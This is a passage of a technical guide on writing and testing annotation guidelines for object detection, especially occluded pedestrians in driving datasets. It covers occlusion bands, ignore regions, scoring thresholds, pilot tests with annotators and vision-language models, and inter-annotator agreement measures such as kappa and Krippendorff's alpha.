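Video and 3D data reduce the guessing. In nuScenes, reviewers checked the size of each object over its whole track, since a person's height does not change when a car blocks part of the view. An annotator who saw a pedestrian's legs two seconds earlier knows roughly where the feet are now. At long range, where there is no lidar data, the nuScenes team still often could not observe a vehicle's length, so they filled in a typical size for that type of vehicle.

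Datasets sometimes have full-extent boxes for reasons unrelated to driving. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, added person boxes to Cityscapes, a set of street images in which annotators had already outlined the visible part of each person. They could have drawn a box around each outline with almost no extra work, but they rejected this for three reasons: the box's width would change with the person's stride, it would be centered on the visible part instead of the body, and it would not match the full-extent boxes in existing datasets such as Caltech and KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012. These reasons are sound, since misaligned boxes make worse training examples, but they concern detectors and comparisons between them rather than driving.

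CityPersons annotators drew a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, and software used it to create a full-extent box 0.41 times as wide as it was high. This works for people who are walking, standing or riding. People who were sitting or in unusual postures got only a box around their visible outline, so a model trained on the whole dataset learns from both conventions.

EuroCity Persons mixes them too, but by location. Annotators estimated parts hidden behind obstacles, but not parts beyond the edge of the image. Judging by the distance formula, this apparent inconsistency probably does little harm, because someone entering from the side of the image usually still has visible feet. The lower edge does cut off feet, but in an image 1,024 pixels high with the horizon in the middle, this happens only within about 3 m of the camera.

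For a system that has to brake, drawing both a full-body box and a box around the visible part seems best. As *Bi-box Regression for Pedestrian Detection* points out, a full-body box alone does not show which part of the person is visible. The second box is needed only for people who are partly hidden. They accounted for about 126,000 of the 350,000 boxes in Caltech Pedestrian, where the whole labeling effort took about 400 hours.

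### How to record what is hidden

VOC annotators record missing parts with two flags, "truncated" and "occluded", whose meanings differ from the definitions above. They mark an object "truncated" if more than 15–20 percent of it lies outside the box, whatever the cause, and "occluded" if something hides more than 5 percent of it inside the box. Our pedestrian behind the car is therefore truncated but not occluded, because the visible box ends where the car begins. A person cut off at the waist by the image edge gets the same flag, so you can't tell from the flag whether the feet are behind something or outside the image.

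Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that the "truncated" flag was originally meant for methods that need images of entire objects. The 2007 labels did not let users pick out clean, unobstructed examples, so the organizers added an "occluded" flag in 2008.

Driving datasets usually sort occlusion into bands instead. The table shows how five driving datasets and *CrowdHuman* (2018), a dataset of crowded scenes, would each label a pedestrian who is 37 percent hidden. The descriptions of the Caltech and KITTI categories come from *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection*, by Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues. The others come from the datasets' own papers and, for nuScenes, from its tutorial.

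| Dataset | Bands | Person 37 percent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | Heavy |
| CityPersons | Reasonable up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | Heavy |
| EuroCity Persons | Low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong over 80% | Low |
| CrowdHuman | Bare up to 30%, partial 30–70%, heavy over 70% | Partial |
| nuScenes | Four bands by visible share, from 0–40% to 80–100% | One of the two middle bands |
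| KITTI | Visible, semi-occluded, fully occluded, truncated | Up to the annotator |

A claim that a detector "handles heavy occlusion" therefore means little without the name of the dataset. The nuScenes figure also measures something different, the share of an object's pixels visible across all six cameras together.

In CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues define the "occlusion ratio" as the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. This is actually the visible share, and the hidden share is one minus it. Someone who copies the formula literally will record a person who is 70 percent hidden as 30 percent hidden, which falls in the "reasonable" band.

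The fixed width also makes some fully visible people count as partly hidden. Braun and colleagues report a median width of 0.34 times the height for their pedestrians. A person of that shape in full view fills only 0.34/0.41, or 83 percent, of a CityPersons full box and so counts as 17 percent hidden. Someone standing sideways with a width of 0.25 times their height would count as 39 percent hidden and be excluded from the group on which researchers usually report results.

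Gilroy and colleagues object that most of these judgments are subjective, and propose a calculation instead. Software looks for 17 body points, such as shoulders, hips and knees, and decides which are visible. Each body part counts as a fixed share of the body, adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns: 9 percent for the head, 18 percent each for the upper and lower torso, and 9 percent for each upper or lower leg. If the car hides our pedestrian's knees and ankles but not the hips, 36 percent is hidden. If it hides the hips too, the figure is at least 54 percent, so a difference of a few pixels can move the pedestrian from one band to another.

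In a test on 200 images with parts of people artificially covered, this method came closer to the true share of hidden pixels than the CityPersons calculation. It is also repeatable. But a trained network supplies part of the reference label, so people whom the network handles poorly may get the wrong band. Braun and colleagues used no automated support in labeling because it might favor certain algorithms in the benchmark.

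An occlusion percentage doesn't show which part of an object is hidden. Parked cars usually hide people's legs, and Braun and colleagues found that people with hidden heads were especially hard for their detector because such people were rare in the training data. The label "moderate occlusion" covers both cases. Drawing a visible box inside a full-extent box distinguishes them, and users can compute any occlusion band from the two boxes.

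### How scoring completes the rule

A label's effect on a score depends on which outputs count as wrong. VOC flagged barely recognizable objects as "difficult", and its scoring does not penalize a detector for either missing or finding them. One of the organizers applied the flag to keep it consistent, considering size, blur, occlusion and whether the class was certain, since an animal in a field of cows might be a sheep. Everingham and colleagues kept these objects in the data for use once methods improved.

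Ignore regions apply the same idea to areas. In EuroCity Persons, a detection that matches no labeled person does not count as a false alarm if more than half of it lies in an ignore region. IoU would not work for this test. If a distant group occupies a region of 200 by 80 pixels and the detector finds one person in it with a box of 30 by 80, the IoU is 0.15, although the detection is probably right. The weakness of the rule is that a detector could also report ten people in a region that contains three without being penalized.

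These regions are common. EuroCity Persons has one for every 2.7 labeled people by day and one for every 1.8 at night, when more people are hard to make out. KITTI calls them "don't care" areas, and Braun and colleagues estimate that it has about 22,600 of them, compared with about 12,700 labeled pedestrians and riders. Waymo has "no label zones", such as the far side of a highway. According to its documentation, the scoring code needs information on whether each prediction overlaps one, presumably so that detectors are not penalized for finding objects that annotators left unlabeled.

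Training code has to exclude these regions as well. Zhang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN learned to treat them as background, even though they might contain people. Fixing this lowered the average share of missed pedestrians on Caltech from 12.7 to 11.4 percent. For pixel labels, Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, likewise advise users to treat heavily occluded objects and crowds, which are labeled "void", as unlabeled in training.

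An ignore rule can also remove people who matter from the score. In EuroCity Persons, annotators labeled people who were lying down, but the benchmark treats everyone with the tag for sitting or lying as an ignore region. A detector that misses every person who has fallen in the road gets the same score as one that finds them all. The three subsets that Braun and colleagues define also stop at 80 percent occlusion, so the child behind the van would have a carefully estimated box that affects none of those scores. Both choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but a carmaker that uses the benchmark as an acceptance test also adopts them, perhaps without noticing.

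CityPersons annotators marked people on posters and in reflections as ignore regions, so a detector can report a person on a billboard without penalty. Braun and colleagues gave them a separate class and count such detections as wrong, because of the detector's purpose. The reflection rule in the negotiation card example needs this stricter treatment. But a written policy works only if annotators follow it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports that in some annotation files, reflections on cars, figures on posters and passengers in buses are labeled "person-group-far-away". A benchmark that ignores distant groups would not penalize a false detection on one of those posters.

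The last part of the rule is how much a detected box must overlap the reference box to count as correct. In VOC, the IoU must exceed 0.5. Everingham and colleagues set this threshold "deliberately low" because the reference boxes are inexact. For example, the best box for a person with arms and legs spread is partly subjective.

That tolerance is too small to cover a difference in convention. Suppose a detector has learned visible boxes and a team scores it against full-extent labels. For our pedestrian, it draws a perfect visible box, but the IoU is exactly 0.5, so the detection fails and counts as both a false alarm and a missed person. When the two boxes have equal widths, their IoU is the visible share of the body. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone who is at least half hidden therefore counts as a miss, however good the detector is. At 0.7, everyone who is at least 30 percent hidden does.

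Summary scores can hide how well a detector handles objects that are hard to see. KITTI sorts objects into easy, medium and hard by box height, occlusion and truncation. *nuScenes Revisited* criticizes the result because, without an overall score, most research papers compare detectors only on cars of medium difficulty and neglect much of the dataset. nuScenes uses a single main score instead, which makes selective reporting harder, but readers have to look further to see how a detector does on people who are half hidden.

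### The same images under three sets of criteria

Most comparisons of labeling rules also use different images, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules had. One experiment avoided this by relabeling the vehicles in the same 1,449 frames from KITTI MoSeg, a subset of KITTI, by hand under three sets of criteria. The original boxes were converted from 3D to 2D, so they covered a vehicle's full size even when much of it was hidden. The researchers listed this among the labeling problems they wanted to fix, although it would have been correct under the EuroCity Persons rules.

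The first and most formal set of criteria required a vehicle to be at least 15 by 15 pixels and at least 20 percent visible. The box had to leave out hidden parts, and its edges could be off by up to 3 pixels. Under the second set, the annotator, who was one of the researchers, marked every vehicle he or she could identify, with few other rules. Under the third, the annotator only deleted boxes that belonged to no visible vehicle or duplicated another box. This removed 612 boxes, or 8.2 percent of the originals.

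The researchers then trained three detectors on each of the four sets of labels, including the original. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLOv5 does both in one step, and DETR uses a transformer to predict boxes from the whole image. The researchers tested each of the 12 trained networks against all four sets, which gave 48 average precision scores at an IoU of 0.5.

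Training on the second set gave the best results when the test labels came from the first or second set, and the first set was next best. Better labels raised scores by up to 9 percent. Training on the third set, with the wrong boxes deleted, helped Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, but DETR scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than when it trained on the original labels, whichever test labels were used. The researchers suggest that DETR needs many examples and had lost some, or that the wrong boxes somehow helped it generalize. They did not test either explanation, and with one network for each combination, some of the difference could be chance.

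All three detectors also scored higher on test labels from the third set than on the original labels, because the third set contained fewer boxes that nobody could have found. A team that tightens its rules for hidden objects should expect its scores to rise even if its model has not improved, and should score its old model on the new labels before reporting progress.

The researchers conclude that strict criteria improve both training and testing, but their results support a narrower claim, because the best training labels came from the loosest criteria. Those labels were also the most numerous and included small and heavily hidden vehicles that the formal criteria excluded, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having more examples. It also does not show whether boxes around an object's visible part are better than boxes around its full extent, since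 the label sets differed in several ways at once. The experiment covered only vehicles.

Strict rules were also hard to follow, and about a tenth of the labels remained open to interpretation. To judge whether 20 percent of a car is visible, an annotator has to know how long the car is, which may require recognizing the model. The 3-pixel tolerance also allows large errors on small objects. A 15-by-15-pixel box drawn 3 pixels too wide and 3 pixels too tall has 44 percent more area than it should.

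The most useful suggestion from this work is to label generously and record each object's occlusion and truncation, so that software can filter the labels afterward. A team can derive the formal set from the generous one, but it cannot recover a child whom the annotators never marked. Each later use, such as training a detector, comparing several, or testing an emergency brake, can have its own cutoff, which someone can change without sending the images back. The annotators need only one rule for when to draw a box.

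## Testing whether the instructions convey the concept

A rule can suit the planner perfectly and still fail because annotators interpret it differently from its author. The author will have trouble noticing this because they already know the answer to every case. A test needs readers who know only what the guideline contains, images that are hard to label under its rules, and answers the author has settled beforehand. A team can run this test on a few hundred images before paying to label a few hundred thousand.

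### Longer text and added pictures

Some of the best evidence on how to write instructions comes from *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), in which annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from keyhole operations. The instructions came in three versions. The minimal version had 168 words on seven slides and covered common cases. The extended version had 446 words and added counterexamples and rare cases, such as text overlaid on the video. The last version had 961 words on 16 slides and added marked-up pictures and more rare cases.

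Four annotation companies, with 156 annotators in total, and 708 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled the same 234 frames. About half the frames came from a hand-picked set that covered conditions such as crossing instruments and poor lighting. Each of the five providers labeled every frame four times under each of the three versions of the instructions, which gives 234 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 14,040 annotated images. Each person saw only one version, and the researchers answered no questions, so the annotators had only the slides to work from.

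The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. They counted a severe error when at least one instrument in an image scored zero, for example because the annotator had missed it. Longer text alone made no significant difference: severe errors rose by a median of 0.4 percent, and individual providers ranged from 31.7 percent fewer to 14.8 percent more. The version with pictures had fewer severe errors than the extended text at every provider, by 13.6 to 52.3 percent, with a median of 33.9 percent. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). If half of all images had a severe error under the minimal text, that would reduce the share to 27 percent.

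The pictures helped annotators recognize what to label, which is the part of the job that a guideline has to teach. This gain came mostly in difficult images, and the pictures did not significantly improve annotators' outlines once they had found an instrument.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of pictures from that of words, because the version with pictures also had twice as much text as the extended one. The first 278 extra words brought no improvement, so the pictures probably explain the gain, but only a version with 961 words and no pictures could have settled it. The study also covers a single dataset. The annotation company understand.ai, which had employed Rädsch, paid for part of the work. These ties matter more for a separate finding that the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for company annotators as for crowd workers. Still, a gap of that size means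 a team should test its guideline on the kind of people who will use it.

Asking annotators whether a guideline is clear cannot replace such a test. In a survey of 298 professional annotators, Rädsch and colleagues found that unclear instructions were the most common cause of problems, ahead of poor concentration (50 percent) and poor images (45 percent). The respondents also expected longer descriptions to help, but longer descriptions did not help in the experiment.

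A team also can't rely on reviewers to correct the errors that poor instructions cause. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same surgical dataset, compared labels before and after the companies' internal quality checks. With the two longer versions of the instructions, the checks left the median Dice score unchanged at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2 percent at the others. Better instructions improved the labels much more. The reviewers had the same slides as the annotators, so they had no better source for the intended meaning. They did help with some difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments.

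People outside a project often can't examine the instructions. Rädsch and colleagues checked the 96 tasks in competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing. For 20 tasks, the organizers had a good reason to withhold the instructions, such as preventing cheating. The organizers of 58 of the other 76 tasks published no instructions, although the society's reporting guideline asks for them. Entrants in those competitions cannot tell whether a model that outlines only the visible part of an instrument has made a mistake or followed a different convention.

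### Letting readers find the gaps

The surgical team knew which rare cases to explain because others had already studied its dataset, but a team with a new class has to discover them. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2022) describes a three-stage process that uses crowd workers to do this. In the Find stage, workers read a short instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for images that it leaves undecided, and give each one a short tag, such as "toy dog". In the Resolve stage, the requester, who commissions the labels, picks some of these images and decides how they should be labeled. In the Label stage, other workers label the data with those decisions added to the instructions.

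Workers found cases that the researchers had not thought of. One submitted an image of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers, who had been thinking of children's toys, learned that the term also means a small breed. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized him as Dog the Bounty Hunter, a television celebrity. Workers who could see earlier submissions produced 14 valid examples out of 15, compared with 9 out of 15 for those who worked alone. But only five of the 14 and four of the 9 were distinct and likely to be useful, so a team should recruit more than a handful of people for this stage.

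The researchers then tested the rulings on 40 images, using three questions that each had two possible meanings. Nine workers judged each image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Random" means the instructions included randomly chosen examples. The last three columns give results for workers who saw the rulings as images, as tags, or as both.

| Question and what the requester meant | No examples | Random | Images | Tags | Both |
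|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves, foxes and similar animals | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: statues, cartoons, toys and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
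| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Rulings helped most when workers would not have guessed the requester's meaning. The researchers had expected lookalike animals to be the more intuitive meaning of "fake dog", but without examples workers did worse than chance on it. An author's sense of what is obvious is therefore weak evidence of what readers will find obvious.

Tags alone beat images alone in all six tasks, which seems to contradict the surgical experiment. The two tasks are probably difficult in different ways. Workers can recognize a cartoon dog but need to know whether cartoons count, which a few words can settle. Annotators looking at a dark, crowded frame from an operation need to know what an instrument looks like. By this reasoning, "people pushing a bicycle are pedestrians" needs only a sentence, while a rule on people behind reflective glass needs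 pictures.

A ruling on one case can also change how workers label cases that nobody has explained. After workers in the task that included wolves learned that robot dogs do not count, their accuracy on stuffed toys, which were not among the examples, rose from 22 percent to between 89 and 100 percent. But accuracy on a group of other unexplained cases fell from 89 percent to between 76 and 80 percent. A team should test both the case a ruling covers and similar cases.

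Collecting more labels per image doesn't solve the problem, because majority voting corrects scattered mistakes but not a misunderstanding that most workers share. With random examples, accuracy on ambiguous images was about 42 percent for both the wolf task and the lookalike task, and the majority of the nine workers was often wrong. The sample was too small for significance tests, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

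### When the author's definition moves

These tests treat the author's answers as fixed, but authors change their minds as they see more data. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37.

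Some of those changes must have been slips, so the researchers also tested whether the changes were symmetrical. Slips should go in both directions about equally often. If 30 pages move from "yes" to "no" and 7 move from "no" to "yes", the person has probably adopted a narrower definition. Six of the nine experts showed a significant shift of this kind.

Definitions can change when people discover new sets of rare positives, as *Machine Teaching* (2017) explains. For example, a guideline author who has decided that anyone on an e-scooter is a rider may reconsider after seeing a child sitting on a parked one.

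Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labeling, lets people sort items into tagged groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labeling cats can keep "lions" and "cat posters" as separate groups and move a whole group if they change their mind. People who worked this way revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) applies a similar idea to data that is already labeled. Software relabels the items for which the recorded information is enough to apply the new definition, and people look only at the rest. If annotators have recorded wheelchair use as an attribute, for example, software can move every wheelchair user from "rider" to "pedestrian" in one step. Otherwise, someone has to look at every rider again.

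### A model as the reader

A model can read a guideline and label a test set overnight without having attended the meetings where the author explained what the text leaves out. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a study of disease names in medical text, points out that if new annotators need training on top of the guideline, the guideline is incomplete, and anyone who wants a model to follow it has to write down the missing knowledge.

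*AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) tests this on nuScenes and PandaSet, two driving datasets with public guidelines. For nuScenes, the models receive the descriptions of 18 classes and four to eight images per class instead of the labeled training set, and have to draw 3D boxes in lidar data. The images come from the training set because those in the guideline may be under copyright. Neither the text nor the images include a 3D box.

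In their best pipeline, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, reads each class description and proposes five other terms for the class, such as "law enforcement officer" for "police officer". The researchers keep the terms that work best with GroundingDINO, a detector that searches images for whatever a text prompt names, and then train the detector further on the few images. Next, software picks out the lidar points that belong to each detected object. Finally, the vision-language model estimates the object's size and direction, and a search finds the position where a box of that size best fits the points and the 2D detection.

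Under the nuScenes scoring rules, the pipeline reaches a mean average precision (the average over all classes) of 25.4. The baselines are Oyster at 6.3, which learns to propose boxes from unlabeled lidar data, and CM3D at 12.1, which combines camera images with lidar.

This progress came mostly from better geometry. Oyster's boxes got their class names from the same further-trained detector that the best pipeline uses, so the rise from 6.3 to 25.4 did not come from recognizing the classes better. When Ma and colleagues gave CM3D that detector, its score rose from 12.1 to 18.2, and improving the 3D boxes and the boxes' confidence scores raised it to 25.4. In 2D, where geometry matters less, the refined class names raised the detector's score only from 20.0 to 20.8.

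The models also had more help than a new annotator would get. The researchers used 570 labeled frames to choose the class terms and a scoring setting, so some of the models' information came from labels rather than the guideline.

### What a model's score can show about the guideline

If a model scores low when given a guideline, the text may be unclear or the model may be poor at using it. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested models on 100 specialized datasets, first with class names alone and then with instructions. Average precision rose from 5.4 to 7.4 for Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 13.3 to 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models received the same instructions, so the opposite changes depend on the models. The researchers suggest that the models expect rigid prompts and make poor use of extra context. The size of Gemini's drop is uncertain, because another table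 gives 5.6 for what seems to be the same test with class names. GPT-4o drafted the instructions and people corrected them, so they may lack the detail of a guideline that grew out of a real project.

Small detectors trained on the full labeled sets scored 55 to 57 on the same benchmark. This comparison is worth running in any such test because if a detector can learn the classes, the labels are consistent enough to learn from, and the low score must have another cause.

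The scoring method can also lower a model's results. Under the exact matching described in *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026), a model that answers "television" gets a false positive if the benchmark uses another name for the same thing. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that some test procedures discard answers outside the class list. Correcting the reference labels for 625 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of everyday images, raised models' accuracy by up to 10.8 percent. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026), a prompt telling the model to examine the image carefully produced better labels than a plain question about the same object.

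A high score does not prove that the guideline is good, because the model may have already learned what a car is, and its training data may have included a public dataset such as nuScenes.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative than a single score. To keep box-drawing errors out of the test, a team can draw the box itself and have the model predict only the class. It can run the same model with class names alone and then with the full guideline to measure how much the text helps. It can also reverse a convention in the guideline, for example by counting people pushing bicycles as riders, and check whether the model's labels change. If they don't, the model is relying on prior knowledge, and its agreement with the original rule isn't evidence that the text conveyed it.

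When several models fail on the same rule, that is a good reason to reread it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which deals with text, uses disagreement between models in a similar way. A language model compares the disputed cases with the definitions to find criteria that the definitions leave open. It then turns these into six questions per label, which experts answer without seeing the cases. For now, the best use of models seems to be finding places where a guideline may be ambiguous, which they can do cheaply. A team still needs people to test whether annotators will understand the guideline.

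### A pilot procedure

A pilot should include random images, which show how well the guideline works on ordinary data. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find missing rules before five people labeled each item. But a situation that occurs in 1 percent of images has only a 39 percent chance of appearing among 50 random ones, so the pilot also needs images chosen for each rule, including cases just on either side of its boundary. A Find stage with outside workers can supply cases that the guideline's author hasn't imagined.

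The author labels all of these images before anyone else does, then labels them again a few weeks later without looking at the earlier answers. If the two sets of answers differ, the rule is not ready for testing.

The readers should come from the workforce that will do the real labeling and be new to the project. Each reads one version of the guideline and labels without help. The team records every question, because each one may point to a gap in the guideline. People who have seen an earlier version or heard a ruling can no longer show whether a later one works on its own, so each round needs new readers and new images.

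The team then compares the readers' labels with the author's, one rule at a time so that common cases don't hide rare ones, and counts missed objects, wrong classes and wrong box extents separately. If the readers agree with each other but not with the author, they have probably formed a different concept, and the team has to change either the text or the concept it intended. If the readers disagree among themselves, the team needs to look more closely, starting with agreement coefficients.

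Five readers are enough to find common misunderstandings. If 30 percent of annotators would misread a rule, the chance that at least one of five does so is 83 percent. But five correct readers don't prove that a rule is clear. If all five read it correctly, the share of annotators who would misread it could still be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 30 out of 30 read it correctly, the limit is about 10 percent. Having the same readers label more images doesn't solve this, because someone who has misread a rule will tend to get every such image wrong. For the few rules that affect safety most, such as whether to label a person lying in the road, it is better to have 30 readers label two images each than to have five readers label twelve each.

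The team can stop testing when new readers meet the limit set for each rule and their questions no longer require new rulings. Each limit should depend on the consequences of an error, so a rule on wheelchair users needs a stricter limit than a rule on traffic cones. If two rounds of rewriting have not improved a rule, a third is unlikely to. It is then better to replace the rule with one that people can apply, or to let annotators flag the case for someone with the authority to decide.

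## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

When annotators in a pilot disagree, the team has to find out how much and why. The simplest measure, the share of items that two annotators label the same way, can be misleading. If 95 percent of the objects in a batch are cars, two people who answer "car" every time without looking agree on every object. Agreement coefficients correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

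### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

In an invented example, two annotators judge 200 candidates, which are places in an image that might show a pedestrian. Both say yes to 120 and no to 50. They disagree on the other 30, and each says yes to 15 of those. They agree on 170 of the 200 candidates, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.85. Each says yes to 135 candidates, or 67.5 percent, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.675² + 0.325² = 0.561. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561), or about 0.66.

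The same number of disagreements can give a very different kappa. If the annotators had agreed on 165 yeses and only 5 noes, they would still agree on 85 percent of the candidates. But two people who each say yes 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent by chance, so kappa would be 0.17. People often read kappa as the percentage of agreement. Saeeda and colleagues, for example, describe a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded their interviews as 80 percent agreement. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a kappa of 0.8 means 90 percent agreement.

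Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ, and D_e is the share expected to differ if all the labels were shuffled among the items. In the example, D_o is 30/200, or 0.15. The 400 labels consist of 270 yeses and 130 noes, so D_e is 2 × 270 × 130 / (400 × 399), or 0.44, and alpha is also 0.66. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some did not label every item.

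Neither coefficient shows which way the splits go. If the same annotator said yes in all 30, alpha would stay at 0.66 and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.67, even though the two annotators would differ systematically. The team should therefore record who gave which label in each split.

The usual cutoffs are rules of thumb. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019), an early attempt to apply alpha to boxes, gives 0.67 as the benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. On another common scale, 0.6 or higher counts as "substantial". The invented annotators meet the 0.6 cutoff and narrowly miss 0.67, but neither cutoff reflects how a wrong label would affect the car.

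### What boxes add

An annotator who draws boxes makes three decisions about each object: whether it exists, what class it belongs to, and where its edges are. Before anyone can measure agreement, software has to match the boxes that refer to the same object. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) describes software that groups boxes from different annotators if they overlap enough, preferring boxes of the same class. Each group counts as one object, and if an annotator who worked on the image has no box in the group, the software enters "no object" as that person's label. It then calculates alpha from the resulting table of labels.

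One method uses the data to set how much two annotators' boxes must overlap to count as the same object. Two annotators' boxes on the same image often mark the same object, whereas boxes from different images overlap only by chance. The method measures the distance between boxes as 1 − IoU (intersection over union) in both cases and sets the threshold where the two distributions cross. In LVIS, a set of everyday images with more than 1,000 classes, the resulting IoU threshold is about 0.5 for large objects but only 0.02 for small ones. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would therefore treat many pairs of boxes around the same small object as two separate objects.

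Recalculating alpha with stricter IoU thresholds shows how much of the disagreement is about edges. For TexBiG, a set of historical document pages on which annotators outlined headings, paragraphs and other parts, alpha was 0.91 at an IoU of 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.9, so the annotators agreed on what was on the page but not on its exact outline. A low alpha for a single class can point to a weak definition. In TexBiG, alpha was 0.99 for page headers and 0.45 for equations. Removing one annotator at a time and recalculating shows whether that person raises or lowers the overall agreement.

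The method can understate agreement when there is only one class. The table contains only objects that at least one annotator found, because nobody records the places where everyone saw nothing. Suppose two annotators both mark nine pedestrians and one of them marks a tenth. D_o and D_e are both 1/10, so alpha is 0, the value expected from random labeling.

Alpha for whether an object is present can depend heavily on the list of candidates that annotators check. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a dataset of outlined objects in kitchen videos, five annotators received a deliberately overlong list of 1,422 objects to look for in 186 images. All five outlined 940 of the objects, all five left 295 blank, and they split on the other 187, or 13 percent. Alpha for existence, calculated from these counts, is 0.84. Excluding the 295 unanimous blanks lowers it to 0.40, although no annotator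 has changed a label. To get a meaningful alpha for "is there a pedestrian?", a team therefore needs a candidate list that includes plausible non-pedestrians, such as statues, posters and bushes. Two alphas are comparable only if their lists were made in the same way.

Agreement on edges misses objects that only one annotator marked. The VISOR team reports an average IoU of 0.90, but only for the 940 objects that everyone outlined. In *RipBench* (2026), a dataset of rip currents (narrow currents that flow away from a beach), two experts each redrew 200 of the other's frames without seeing the existing labels. The median IoU was 0.785 in one direction and 0.814 in the other. The experts had settled beforehand which frames showed a current, so these figures measure only how closely their outlines match once they agree that a current is there.

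*ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working with adults, reports the rate of missed objects separately. The annotators rarely disagreed about whether a hand was present, but their average IoU was 0.84 and 0.87 for adults' left and right hands and 0.66 and 0.69 for children's. Some of this gap is probably due to the measure, because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects. Shifting a box 2 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically gives an IoU of 0.97 if the box is 200 by 500 pixels and 0.76 if it is 20 by 50.

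A newer measure uses no thresholds. In *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026) find the way to turn one annotator's boxes into the other's with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for matching two boxes is larger the farther apart they are and the less their classes agree, and each unmatched box adds a fixed penalty. Suppose one annotator draws three boxes and the other draws two. If the two matches have penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 and the leftover box has a penalty of 0.5, the average is 0.8/3, or 0.27, and the agreement score is 0.73. Comparing this penalty with the penalty for boxes from different images gives a version of alpha.

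To test the measure, they shifted boxes on photographs of acne by increasing amounts and checked whether the score fell each time. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss of agreement was 0.998 for their measure, compared with 0.790 for both alpha with an overlap threshold and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Those two scores hardly change while the boxes overlap enough to match, then drop suddenly. However, random shifts are not human mistakes, and users have to choose the penalty for an unmatched box. The measure looks useful for ranking images by how badly they need review, but separate figures for existence, class and edges are better for finding out why annotators disagree.

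### Where the splits fall

In the invented example, a kappa of 0.66 doesn't show what went wrong, so the team sorts the 200 candidates by how much of the possible person is hidden. The 40 most hidden candidates account for 24 of the 30 splits. The annotators split on 60 percent of those candidates and on less than 4 percent of the other 160. Careless annotators would also have made mistakes on people in plain view, so the rule for occluded people is the most likely cause.

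The direction of the splits can also hint at their cause. If one annotator labeled people who are at least 10 percent visible and the other required 20 percent, only the first would say yes in every split. In the example, each annotator said yes in 15 of the 30 splits, so even if all six splits on the less hidden candidates went the same way, at least 9 of the other 24 went each way. The annotators therefore don't seem to be following different visibility limits. More likely, each decides case by case because the rule is vague or the image shows too little.

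With more than two annotators, the team can also check who agrees with whom. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found that agreement between one pair of TexBiG annotators was 0.95, while agreement between one of them and a third was 0.76. They call groups of annotators who agree closely with each other "schools of thought". Lasting groups suggest that people have filled a gap in the guideline in different ways, since slips would not produce them.

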